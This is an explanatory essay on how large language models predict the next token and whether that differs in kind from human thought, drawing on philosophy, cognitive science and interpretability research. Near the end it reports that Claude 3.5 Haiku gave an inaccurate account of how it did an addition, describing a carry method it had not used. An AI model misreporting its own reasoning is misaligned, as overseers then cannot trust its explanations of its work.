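# Next-word prediction and human thought: whether they differ in kind, and whether one is worse

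## How a language model chooses the next word

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their fluency raises the question of whether what the program does is a different kind of thinking from a person's. Whether it is a worse kind is a separate question, because thinking can differ in kind without being worse.

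*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes critics who would say that next-word prediction differs in kind from human thought and is worse, because they attribute the models' successes to memorization and shallow pattern matching. Other researchers credit the models with linguistic and cognitive capacities much like those of people. A middle position is that the process differs from human thought but is no worse. Each position depends on some account of what happens between the model receiving a question and producing its first word, so the mechanism needs explaining first.

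### From text to vectors

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Given "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris" and a very low one to "cheese".

Strictly speaking, a language model chooses the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the word "induction" is number 14355 (Pietsch 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*). GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000. Common English words mostly stay whole, but text in other languages breaks into more pieces. The German title of Einstein's paper on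 mass and energy, for example, has 12 words and becomes 27 tokens.

Each token number then points to a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token inside the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and, for the larger of its two models, vectors of 7,168 numbers, so that model's table holds more than 900 million numbers. Training sets these values, and tokens with similar meanings tend to end up with similar embeddings. At this point the embedding is static, so "bank" has the same row whether the text is about rivers or loans.

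A language model uses a transformer to take context into account. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this network design for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer revises the vector at every position in the text in two steps, the first of which is attention.

For attention, the layer multiplies each token's current vector by three matrices of trained weights, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token. To update the vector at "is", it takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key of every token so far (multiply the matching entries, add up the results). The more closely a key matches the query, the higher its score. A function called softmax, worked through below, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer then forms the weighted sum of the values. In symbols, with the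 queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that number. If "France" has a weight of 0.6 and "capital" a weight of 0.3, most of what attention adds to the vector at "is" comes from those two words.

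A layer runs many such operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original design had eight heads per layer, and the larger DeepSeek model has 128. Different heads can track different relations. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head might carry information from "class" to "it".

A mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, so the vector at "is" can depend only on "is" and the tokens before it. Because a weighted sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each embedding to encode the token's position.

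The layer's second step is a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In the 2017 design, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The larger DeepSeek model has 384 alternative networks for this step in each layer. It runs six of them for each token, plus one that always runs, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights take part in processing a token.

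The original transformer had six layers on the output side, and the larger DeepSeek model has 61. After the last layer, the vector at "is" has become contextual, meaning that it depends on the whole text so far. Researchers have to find out by experiment what the layers have computed, since no programmer wrote it down.

### From the last vector to a word

Only the final vector at the last position counts for the next token. The model compares it with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, again by dot product, and so gives each candidate a score. (Vaswani and colleagues used the same table of numbers for the output vectors as for the embeddings at the input.)

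As a simplified example, suppose each vector has two numbers and there are three candidate tokens. After "The capital of France is", the final vector is (2, 1), and the output vector for "Paris" is (1.5, 1). The score for "Paris" is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of all three, about 66.9. The resulting fractions are positive and add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities.

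| Candidate | Output vector | Score | *e* to the score | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.816 | 0.29 |
| London | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.182 | 2.46 |
| cheese | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 8.95 |

The last column is the surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, measured in bits. A token with probability one would have a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The surprisal is 0.29 bits if the text continues with "Paris" and nearly nine bits if it continues with "cheese".

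The software then has to pick one token. It could always take the top candidate, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. Instead, it usually draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which in the toy example would print "London" about 18 times in 100. In a real vocabulary, however, tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, each with a tiny probability, together come up often enough to produce weird sentences. So engineers commonly divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.95, and at a temperature of 2 it drops to 0.66. The model produces the same scores in either case, but a higher temperature makes the draw more likely to pick a token other than the top one.

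Suppose the draw yields "Paris". The software appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again on "The capital of France is Paris", which may yield a full stop, and so on until the draw produces a special token that marks the end of the response. From the second round onwards, the model's input includes its own output, which is processed in the same way as the user's question. Because of the mask, a new token does not alter the vectors at earlier positions, so the software can store the keys and values from earlier rounds and reuse them. The weights stay fixed throughout. Whatever a model picks up from the examples and facts in a conversation is held in the context and in the stored keys and values, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, it is lost when the conversation ends.

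### Pretraining

Training sets the weights, starting from random numbers. A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would have a surprisal of about 17 bits at every position. Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, lowers this surprisal.

Developers feed the model text that already exists, mostly web pages along with books, code and scientific papers. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer at each position is just the token that comes next in the document. The quantity to minimize, the loss, is the average surprisal of those tokens:

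$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of positions and $p$ is the probability the model gave to $w_{t+1}$, the token that came next. Training programs generally use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. The model predicts each token from the true text before it, whatever it predicted earlier. If it had favoured "London", the next prediction would still start from "The capital of France is Paris".

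An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The toy example shows one such step, with the final vector fixed at (2, 1) and only the output vectors adjusted. Calculus gives the rule that each output vector moves by the step size times the error in its probability times the final vector. The right probability for "Paris" was 1 and the model gave 0.816, an error of 0.184. With a step size of 0.5, the output vector for "Paris" moves from (1.5, 1) to about (1.68, 1.09). "London" should have had a probability of 0 but had 0.182, so its vector moves the other way, to about (0.82, 0.41). The vector for "cheese" hardly moves because its probability was almost right. When the model predicts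 again, "Paris" has a probability of about 0.92, and its surprisal has fallen from 0.29 bits to 0.13.

In a real model, the same correction runs back through every layer and into the embedding table, so the embeddings also take on values that help predict upcoming tokens. Each step averages over a large batch of text. The larger DeepSeek model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, so its weights were adjusted at least about 350,000 times. Its developers also added a lower-weighted term to the loss for predicting one token further ahead.

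Predicting the next word in a text can require very different kinds of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is", which requires some arithmetic to complete, and "The room wasn't just big it was", which requires a sense that "enormous" is stronger than "big". They also give "The professor said that", after which repeated examples of "he" can teach the model to associate professors with men. They compare this training to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and is told the right letter after each wrong guess. Pretraining uses the correct word to adjust the model's weights.

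### Post-training and chain of thought

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not much use as an assistant. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable guess at the next line in a list of such requests. Post-training turns the base model into one that answers. It begins with instruction tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining but on instructions paired with good responses, and counts only the response tokens. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the other. Jurafsky and Martin's January 2026 textbook draft stops there, but their August draft adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this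 stage, the model writes out solutions to problems with checkable answers, typically in mathematics, and training shifts the weights towards the correct responses. The reward depends on whether the whole response passes the check, so no document supplies the right next token. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the developers used instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other domains. They then trained a single model, on text it had generated itself, to match the probabilities of more than ten of these specialists.

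Models also get much of their training in chain of thought, the intermediate text they write before an answer, on problems whose answers can be checked. In 2022 researchers elicited it by putting worked solutions into the prompt; current models produce it by default. For example, if a question asks how many slices someone eats in finishing two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8, the model first writes that the large pizzas come to 32 slices and the small ones to 16. Those figures are then part of the text, so the model can use them through attention when it predicts the total, 48. The prediction loop is the same as before, but the model does more computation because every extra token requires another pass through the whole stack of layers. The DeepSeek models have three settings, one that answers at once and two that first write their reasoning between special markers,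 and the developers trained each with its own penalty on length. In the larger model, a chain of a thousand tokens requires a thousand passes through 61 layers before the first word of the answer appears.

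## When two ways of thinking differ in kind

A transformer multiplies vectors by matrices on computer chips, while a brain passes signals between living cells. The claim that they think in different kinds of ways goes beyond these differences, and it needs a definition of "kind". Biologists and philosophers were working on a definition long before language models existed, because they disagreed about whether people differ in kind from other animals.

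### Degree and kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin described the difference between human and animal minds as "one of degree and not of kind", but he still thought it was large. Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?!*, quotes passages in which Darwin calls the difference "enormous" and expects it to remain "immense" even if people improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog from the wolf.

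The American philosopher Mortimer Adler defined differences in degree and differences in kind in his 1967 book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*. His *Intellect* (2020), a reissued chapter from about twenty years after the book, gives the definitions in brief. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has even a single property that the other lacks altogether, however much else they have in common. A triangle differs in kind from a circle because it has angles and a circle has none.

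Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argued that human minds have something that other minds lack. Many animals can learn that two things look alike, but on this account only people compare relations with each other. A preschool child, for example, understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests do not look like doghouses. Yet Penn and colleagues use Darwin's vocabulary to state their thesis, describing a difference "in degree" in how closely minds approximate a physical symbol system, an idealised machine that manipulates symbols by rules. Apparently the same gap can count as one of degree or of kind, depending on which property a researcher picks.

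A gap can also look like a difference in kind only because the intermediate cases are gone. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf made this reply in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), noting that all the closely related hominids have died out. According to Economos's *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), Adler called a difference in kind merely apparent in his 1967 scheme if it is really a large difference in degree with the intermediate cases missing. Nobody has built anything halfway between a transformer and a brain either, so the lack of intermediates is weak evidence of a difference in kind here too.

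Adler called a difference in kind superficial if an underlying difference in degree explains it, and radical if none does. Ice, water and vapour seem to differ in kind, since people can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale vapour. This difference is superficial because all three consist of the same molecules, whose motion varies only in degree, with a change of state at certain thresholds. Adler hesitated to give even one example of a radical difference from physics or from the rest of the living world, because he expected that someone would find an underlying difference in degree.

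Critics who say that next-word prediction differs in kind from human thought usually mean a radical difference, one that no increase or decrease in a shared property would remove. On that view, a model with ten times as many layers would still not think as people do. If pattern matching instead turned into reasoning once a network passed a certain size, small and large models would differ only superficially.

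Economos, writing at the RAND Corporation, objected that Adler's definitions were too broad. Under them, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and every physical object differs radically from every other, because no two can be in the same place at the same time. Economos suggested restricting which properties count. Comparing language models with people requires the same restriction. Language models have tokenizers and people do not, which is a difference in kind by Adler's definition but doesn't establish whether their thinking differs in kind. The property in dispute is the mode of reasoning, meaning the procedure and the format of representation a system uses to get from a question to an answer.

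### Same answers, different procedures

In *The difference it makes*, a lecture given in Chicago, Adler (1966) considered whether human conceptual thought requires something immaterial in addition to a brain. He proposed a test that did not depend on how a machine worked. If engineers built one that could converse in ordinary English, he said, it would decisively refute the idea that thought requires something immaterial, and the difference between people and other animals would turn out to be superficial. Chatbots now hold such conversations. At most, this shows that a material system can do it, not that chatbots and people do it in the same way.

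The neuroscientist David Marr separated these questions by describing an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level specifies the problem the system solves, meaning which output goes with each input. The algorithmic level specifies how the system represents the inputs and the steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts. For a pocket calculator, the three levels would be multiplication, a method for multiplying binary numbers, and circuits.

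A way of reasoning belongs to the middle level. Dawson (2013) notes in *Mind Body World* that engineers can make the same logical component out of water channels, electronics or neural circuits. So the difference between chips and living cells does not by itself make the reasoning different.

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same answers to the same questions, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure to reach them. Weakly equivalent systems can work differently, since there are infinitely many procedures for computing any one function. Dawson's examples are two early chatbots. PARRY imitated a patient with paranoia, and forty psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews did no better than chance at telling it from real patients. ELIZA, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and putting pieces of the user's sentence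 into templates. Some users were hard to convince that they had not been talking to a person.

Zenon Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of the 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, argues that psychologists could establish strong equivalence even though they can observe only behaviour. Behaviour includes signs of how much work each answer took, as well as the answer itself. If two systems share a procedure, the problems that take one more work should also take the other more work.

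Multiplication is a simple example. One way to work out 23 × 4 is to start from zero and add 23 four times. Another is the column method taught in school, which multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other and then adds up the results.

| Problem | Answer | Repeated addition | Column multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 4 | 92 | 4 additions | 2 single-digit products |
| 23 × 9 | 207 | 9 additions | 2 single-digit products |
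| 23 × 400 | 9,200 | 400 additions | 6 single-digit products |

Both methods get every answer right, so exam marks wouldn't show which one a student used. The methods differ in how the amount of work grows. Going from 23 × 4 to 23 × 400 multiplies the work by 100 under repeated addition but by only three under the column method (ignoring the final adding up). Going from 23 × 4 to 23 × 9 more than doubles the number of additions under repeated addition but leaves the number of products in the column method unchanged.

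Raw speed doesn't distinguish one method from another. A computer that multiplies by repeated addition, at a microsecond per addition, finishes 23 × 400 in 400 microseconds. That is far faster than a pupil with a pencil, but the computer is still using the more laborious method. The methods differ in how the amount of work changes from problem to problem. A pupil who works out 23 × 4 and writes two zeros after it shows yet another pattern, because 23 × 400 takes the same two single-digit products as 23 × 4.

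The format of a representation also affects how much work it takes to answer a question. Dawson compares a table of distances between cities in Alberta with a map. In the table, finding the distance from Edmonton to Fort McMurray takes one lookup (439 kilometres), but finding the direction takes a long calculation. On a map, the direction is easy to see, but the distance has to be measured. A system that answers distance questions quickly and direction questions slowly is probably using something more like the table.

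The test is better at ruling procedures out than at proving them. Pylyshyn treats a matching pattern of resource use as necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient, since two different procedures could slow down on the same problems. Resource use is also hard to measure. Psychologists mostly rely on reaction time, which tracks the number of mental steps only if each step takes about the same time. For a language model, the closest counterpart is the length of its chain of thought, since a longer chain means more computation.

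Reaction times can also reflect what people think they are supposed to do. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, a lecture from the late 1990s, Pylyshyn discusses an experiment by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn in which people memorised a map, pictured it, focused on one place and pressed a button when they could "see" another. They took longer when the places were farther apart, and most researchers concluded that mental images have something like spatial size. Pylyshyn's group then had people imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, and distance no longer affected how long they took. Kosslyn's participants had probably been imagining what scanning a real map would be like.

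Some psychologists, more pessimistically, conclude that behaviour can never decide between two models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replied that one could say the same of any science. With enough adjustments to the laws of physics, one could maintain that the earth is flat, but nobody wants a theory that needs repair after each new observation. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes a narrower objection, that timing and similar evidence cannot favour one model of thought over another unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. If so, psychologists would have to study procedures and brains together. This objection still applies to humans, but it has less force for language models, because researchers can read every vector in the network while it runs.

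### What mistakes reveal

Errors can identify a procedure, just as the time it takes can. Suppose a child answers 52 − 37 = 25 and 81 − 46 = 45. Both answers follow from one rule, which is to take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The rule gives the right answer to 58 − 37, where no borrowing is necessary, so only the mistakes show that the child is using it. *Constraining Functional Architecture* describes research from around 1980 that used detailed rules of this sort, and no reaction times, to explain children's seemingly random subtraction errors.

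In a 2001 study described by Penn and colleagues, Joël Fagot and colleagues showed two baboons and two adult humans a sample of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The task was to choose another display with the same relation among its icons. Both species learned to do this, even with icons they had never seen. Cutting the sample to two icons made little difference to the humans. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched, but fell to chance when they differed.

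That lopsided failure makes sense if the baboons were judging how much variety a display contained. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is four bits for 16 different icons but only one bit for two different icons, which is harder to tell from the zero bits of a matching pair. Most people treat "same" and "different" as a sharp division, so a single mismatch is enough for them to call a display different. Even so, baboons and people had performed similarly on the original displays. Four subjects is a small sample, but pigeons and baboons in other experiments also found such tasks much easier with 16 items than with two.

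Sceptics about human-like thought in language models argue that shared mistakes don't establish a shared procedure, because a system can predict something well without working like the thing it predicts. A programmer can work out what a short Python program will print without the computer's step of translating it into machine instructions. Likewise, a model could predict human text, including its mistakes, without going through the steps that led people to write it. The model and a hurried person may also make similar errors simply because they are about equally good at the task. The sceptics' argument covers single predictions, not what a model can do with a chain of thought.

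The objection is strong when the model and the person match only in how often they make errors, or in making more of them on harder questions. It is weaker when they give the same odd wrong answer, such as 25 for 52 − 37. Even then, the model might have learned that answer from text about pupils' mistakes.

A defender of the view that a model's single prediction resembles a human snap judgement has proposed a test that avoids this problem by using new material. Researchers would choose a process that generates a partly predictable sequence, train both a person and a transformer to predict it, and compare the types of errors they make. Completely different types of errors would be evidence against the view. The defender concedes that a model would also be evidence against it if the model could debug an unfamiliar, complex system without outside tools, by building up an understanding of how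 its parts work. Current models do debug unfamiliar software, but they typically use long chains of thought and run the code, so their success is little evidence about a single prediction. The sceptics doubt that comparing errors could settle the matter unless researchers also examined the mechanisms behind them.

Many studies have now tested how closely models' answers match people's. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments from cognitive science, mostly on everyday reasoning about objects, causes and other people. It compared the models' average answers with people's using R², the squared correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match. On the text experiments, one half of the human participants matched the other half with an R² of 0.93, while the best model reached 0.59. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but on these tasks they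 are still some way from even weak equivalence.

A mismatch in answers does not prove a different procedure. Pylyshyn gives the sentence "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it." Most readers take "he" to be John. A reader who knows that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it will take "he" to be Fred. Both readers infer the most likely meaning from what they know, but they know different things. Wu and colleagues did not analyse response times, so their results cannot show whether the same questions required more processing in both the models and the people.

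### Four places to look for a difference

A language model's thinking could differ from a person's in the task that trained it, the format of its representations, its link to the world, or the way its conclusions follow from its premises. The training task does not determine the procedure a learner ends up with, though critics often start from it because pretraining rewards predicting the next token and children are not raised that way. For example, children who take the same subtraction lessons learn different faulty rules. A child who learned arithmetic from flash cards and one who learned it by helping in a shop may both end up using the column method.

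A difference in format also does not settle whether two ways of thinking differ in kind. Embeddings are lists of numbers and do not look much like sentences or mental pictures. Yet Dawson and colleagues used a statistical method to turn the table of distances between Alberta cities into a map. They could do this because the distances already contained the information about where the cities lay. The change of format made some questions easier to answer and others harder, but the cities and the distances between them stayed much the same.

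A system's link to the world can also be independent of how it draws conclusions. Suppose John is married to either Mary or Susan, and he is not married to Susan. Then he is married to Mary. Pylyshyn points out that the same inference works with "P or Q" and "not Q", so a machine can carry it out with no connection to any John or Mary. Someone who has known the couple for years might still make a mistake in the inference.

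Many everyday inferences are content-specific, meaning that they depend on what the premises are about. If a wine glass falls onto a stone floor, most people conclude that it broke, though no rule about "or" and "not" lets them infer this. A missing link to the world might well matter more for these inferences than for ones that follow from such rules. But that depends on what a reasoner can learn about glasses and floors from text, which we can't determine from the training task alone.

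## Whether a model trained to predict words does nothing else

Many critics of language models argue from the training task all the same, usually with the word "just". A chatbot is just a next-word predictor, they say, so it can't be thinking. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token.
2. A system trained only to do one thing does only that thing.
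3. Predicting the next token is not thinking.
4. Therefore a language model does not think.

If the first three statements are true, the fourth follows. Published critics rarely put it so baldly, and their version is harder to answer.

### The critics' version

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave language models their best-known nickname, "stochastic parrots". They defined a stochastic parrot as a system that stitches together sequences of words like those in its training text, using statistics about how words combine, without any reference to meaning. The linguist Emily Bender called language models "just models of the distributions of word forms" in an interview with In These Times, *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*.

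Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that calling a model a parrot is different from calling it a next-word predictor. Real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything, and a system that predicts words might in principle use their meanings to do it. The parrot charge is mainly about meaning, while the claim that a model "just" predicts words is about what happens between the question and the answer.

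Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), observe that language is so central to how people understand each other that it is difficult to read fluent text without imagining a mind behind it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that readers work out what someone with certain beliefs must have been trying to convey by choosing those words, rather than simply extracting a meaning from the words themselves. They do the same by reflex when a program produced the text, so a fluent answer is poor evidence of thought. Bender suggests that when a system appears to reason, it may instead be repeatedly outputting likely next words, which the people testing it interpret as reasoning. Bender argues that claims about the system's capabilities are unsupported until someone has a theory of how it gets its right answers.

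This argument is better than the four-line one because it doesn't assume that a system can do only what its developers trained it to do. It relies on simplicity, since if next-word prediction already accounts for the output, the explanation doesn't need to include thinking. Bender's demand for an account of how models get their right answers is also reasonable, and researchers have since supplied parts of one.

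### Training beyond prediction

Developers no longer train chatbots only to predict the next token. In the later stages of post-training, they reward whole responses that people prefer or that pass a check, whether or not those responses match any existing text.

In an article summarised by the blogger Stephen Downes, Garrin McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other learns partly from games it has generated itself, and chooses the move with the highest probability of winning. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor. A language model that has learned from checked maths solutions is somewhat like the second program, because its token probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what a human author would write next.

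Grzankowski, Downes and Forber make a similar point with household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds after children started playing with it. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has hardly changed the basic product for that purpose, so on this account it is still a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh, because developers keep adjusting the weights for new purposes such as answering questions.

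That may settle what a chatbot is for, but it explains less about how one works. A manufacturer can turn a cleaner into a toy without changing much of the recipe, and critics can reply that post-training is similarly a thin layer over what pretraining built. They could also restrict their argument to base models, which are trained only to predict words. So it matters whether training on prediction alone could produce anything besides prediction.

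### From the training task to the process

Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", in which people argue that because pretraining minimises next-token prediction error, a language model only predicts tokens, and so can't have sophisticated abilities such as reasoning. Besides ignoring post-training, people who argue this mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

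Knowing what task a model was trained on is not enough to know how it does the task. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers as on a clock face, where counting starts again after a fixed number. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the results. At first the network memorised answers, getting every sum in its training set right but doing badly on sums that the researchers had held back. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got the held-back sums right too. Nanda and colleagues worked out the new procedure, which treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotating around a circle. Once the network had learned this procedure, it lost the memorised answers. It had changed from recalling answers to calculating them, although the training task stayed the same throughout.

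In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander uses evolution to argue that a model trained to predict words may do more than that. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people doing a maths problem are thinking about the maths, not about sex or even about how the right answer will lead to good grades, a good job and eventually children. A monk takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolved for reproduction. Nobody concludes from this evolutionary history that people are "just" survival-and-reproduction machines that don't really think.

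Alexander admits that the analogy is slightly off. Evolution built brains that then learn for themselves, so its counterpart is the AI company, and the closer match for next-token prediction is the brain's prediction of its sensory input. Another difference favours the critics, since most of what people do is not reproduction, whereas every output of a language model is a set of probabilities for the next token. In that sense a model does nothing else, but this describes only the form of its output. Similarly, knowing that a novelist at a keyboard only presses one key after another tells us very little about how novelists construct plots. In terms of Marr's levels, "predicts the next token" describes the problem that the system solves but not the algorithm it uses.

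Saying that a model "just" predicts words adds the claim that prediction leaves nothing for reasoning to explain. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for an argument of this sort. Accepting the prediction explanation has to mean rejecting the reasoning one, and the prediction explanation has to be better. The first condition is harder to establish than it looks. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass in terms of nerve signals, and it can still be true that the person reached for it because they were thirsty. Anyone who thinks that word prediction rules out reasoning in a model has to explain why nerve signals don't rule it out in people. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the two explanations sometimes conflict. For example, when a model reports having conscious experiences, its training on text full of such reports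 is plausibly a complete explanation.

The explanation that a model predicts the next token fits any output after the fact, but we can't use it to forecast which problems the model will solve. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact doesn't explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but isn't much help with whisking an egg. Grzankowski and colleagues also ask why a critic should stop at tokens, since one could equally say that the model just crunches numbers. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call such dismissals "Justaism" and object that the people who make them don't specify which critical capacities the models supposedly lack.

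These replies answer the claim that models "just" predict words, but they don't establish that any model reasons. The idea that a model reasons is also a hypothesis, and it can be tested. A model that solved a problem by reasoning should usually be able to solve the same problem with the details changed, and models have sometimes failed such tests badly.

### What it takes to predict a word

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that the task of predicting the next word itself includes problems that people solve by reasoning. Their example is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", where predicting the next word amounts to solving a logic problem. The claim that "predicting the next token is not thinking" seems right for a simpler case such as "The capital of France is", which takes only a remembered fact.

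The best-known example comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that predicting it well requires understanding the story.

This shows what a perfect predictor would need, but a real model only has to lower its average surprisal, and one name on the last page contributes very little to that average. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and four suspects who look equally likely. A model that guesses has a surprisal of two bits at the name, and a model that has solved the case has almost none. Averaged over the whole book, solving the case lowers surprisal by 0.00002 bits per token. A shortcut, such as favouring the least suspicious character, would achieve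 part of that reduction. If the novel is famous, the model may also have seen the solution in a plot summary.

On the other hand, keeping track of who was where, and who knows what, helps a model predict thousands of words, so the pressure to learn that is much greater. Goldstein and Levinstein argue similarly that some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Training on prediction can therefore favour reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee it. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it gets to a word by reasoning or by a shortcut.

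### What researchers have found inside models

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Othello-GPT had no post-training of the kind chatbots get, so it is a fair test of what prediction alone can produce.

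Othello-GPT learned to give legal moves a high probability. There are far too many possible games to memorise, and the researchers also tested for memorisation by leaving out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model did equally well on those games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict some piece of information from a model's internal vectors. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it did, the researchers altered the vectors as if a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would have been legal on the altered board. The model had therefore been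 computing the position and using it to predict the next move.

However, in 2024 another group of researchers examined how Othello-GPT calculates its board and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". As Millière and Buckner describe it, the model combines many independent, local rules, some of which conflict, into a prediction that is usually right. A programmer would have written a few general rules that apply everywhere. Still, the local rules are about squares and discs, which did not appear in the training data, so "statistics about which move follows which" isn't a good description of the process either.

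Such patchwork can be fragile. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan, and it learned to give valid directions almost every time. But the street map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that do not exist. Closing 1% of the real streets cut the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

These networks were small, and each did a single task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute network that imitates the original but has components that are easier to interpret, such as one that becomes active for a particular word. For a given prompt, they traced which components influenced which others, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing the corresponding patterns in the original model.

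In one experiment, researchers gave a model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, since it could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

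Training a model to predict only the next token can still lead it to plan ahead. Through attention, the vector at a line break in a poem feeds into the predictions for all the words that follow. When backpropagation corrects an error in one of those later words, it also adjusts the calculations at the line break. Training therefore shapes each vector to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. Human poets often choose the rhyme first and write towards it, so a model that does the same will better predict the words in the middle of the line.

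The team also found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes in parallel. One estimates the answer as somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they give 95. The components for the last digit were also active in texts that don't pose a maths problem. In a journal citation, for example, the year can depend on the volume number and the year the journal started, so predicting the last digit of the year requires addition.

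When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not the procedure it had used. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add because adding made the right digits easier to predict. The model and a pupil who carries the 1 are only weakly equivalent, because they get the same answer by different procedures.

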